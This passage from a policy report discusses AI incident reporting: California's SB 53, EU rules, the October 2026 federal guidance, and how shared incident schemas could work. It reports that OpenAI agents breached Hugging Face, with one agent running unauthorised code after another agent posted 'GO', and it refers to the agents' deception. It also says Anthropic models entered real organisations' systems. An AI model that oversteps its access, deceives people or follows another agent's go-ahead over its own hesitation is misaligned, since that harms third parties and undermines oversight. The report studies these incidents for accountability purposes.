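The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, which the EU's rules do not require. An investigation on terms the company must agree to, like METR's, can explain a model's behaviour without covering what managers knew.

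The last two recommendations are a trial of safe harbours (legal protections for companies that report early and candidly) and a duty to fix failures and share the lessons. The breach shows how sharing can uncover other incidents. At the August hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted her company to review 141,000 of its test logs. The company found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems.

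A safe harbour is harder to design. It should protect a company from penalties for reporting an incident, but if it also blocked claims over the harm, Hugging Face could lose its remedy against OpenAI.

### The federal steps of October 2026

The US government began building a reporting system in October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation.

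The guidance opens channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It also advises developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what an agent did, find the root causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system. These steps would produce much of the evidence that incident databases lack, but the guidance is not binding.

Its most useful contribution to coding is to distinguish the source of an incident from its target. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer notes that the two can overlap. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, so the two companies could correctly file different reports about it. Without a shared identifier, a database that received both reports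 might count the breach twice.

The guidance excludes actions that an adversary directs, as in EchoLeak, but in the breach one agent acted on another agent's instruction. It hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after the other agent posted "GO" on the message board. Both were OpenAI's agents in the same episode, so the coder should treat the agents together as the source. Someone coding the first agent alone might conclude that it had followed an outsider's instruction.

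### One schema or separate records

A single schema for regulators and researchers would let a company describe an incident once and let analysts compare cases across countries. The OECD hoped to achieve this with its 29 common criteria. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and simpler forms would remove one of them.

However, a regulator needs enough information within days to decide whether to act, while a researcher can wait for a technical report. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected intent, autonomy level and sector because a decision to escalate does not depend on them. These are among the most useful fields for research on agents and misuse.

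Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through a portal provided by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. LAist reports that Cal OES will publish summary reports starting in 2027, but companies' trade-secret claims may limit what they contain. Researchers would know less about the Hugging Face breach from a legal database alone than they do from the two companies' public accounts.

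Legal definitions also change for political reasons. New York replaced its definition before the law took effect, and California may now tighten its own. A database that used "critical safety incident" as a category would have to recode old cases after each amendment, or accept a trend that reflected only changes in the law. Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments eventually have to reconcile conflicting legal definitions, which cause friction because they determine companies' duties, but that research taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions.

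The best arrangement is a small set of shared facts with separate legal and research records attached. The shared part would contain an identifier, the dates, the parties, the system, the boundary crossed and the confirmed harm. Regulators could keep confidential evidence in their own records, and researchers could add codes for autonomy, cause and potential severity. The public record would list legal decisions without adopting their categories:

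| Rule | Status of the Hugging Face breach | Source of the status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI rules | Authorities notified | OpenAI, as GovAI reports | By 18 September 2026 |
| SB 53 | Below the reporting threshold | Cal OES official | 10 August 2026 |
| California law on nuisance and business practices | Lawsuit filed | Attorney general | 16 November 2026 |

If a court later finds that the agents' deception did meet SB 53's test, an editor can add a row for the finding and keep the official's earlier statement. The research codes and the facts about the breach would stay the same.
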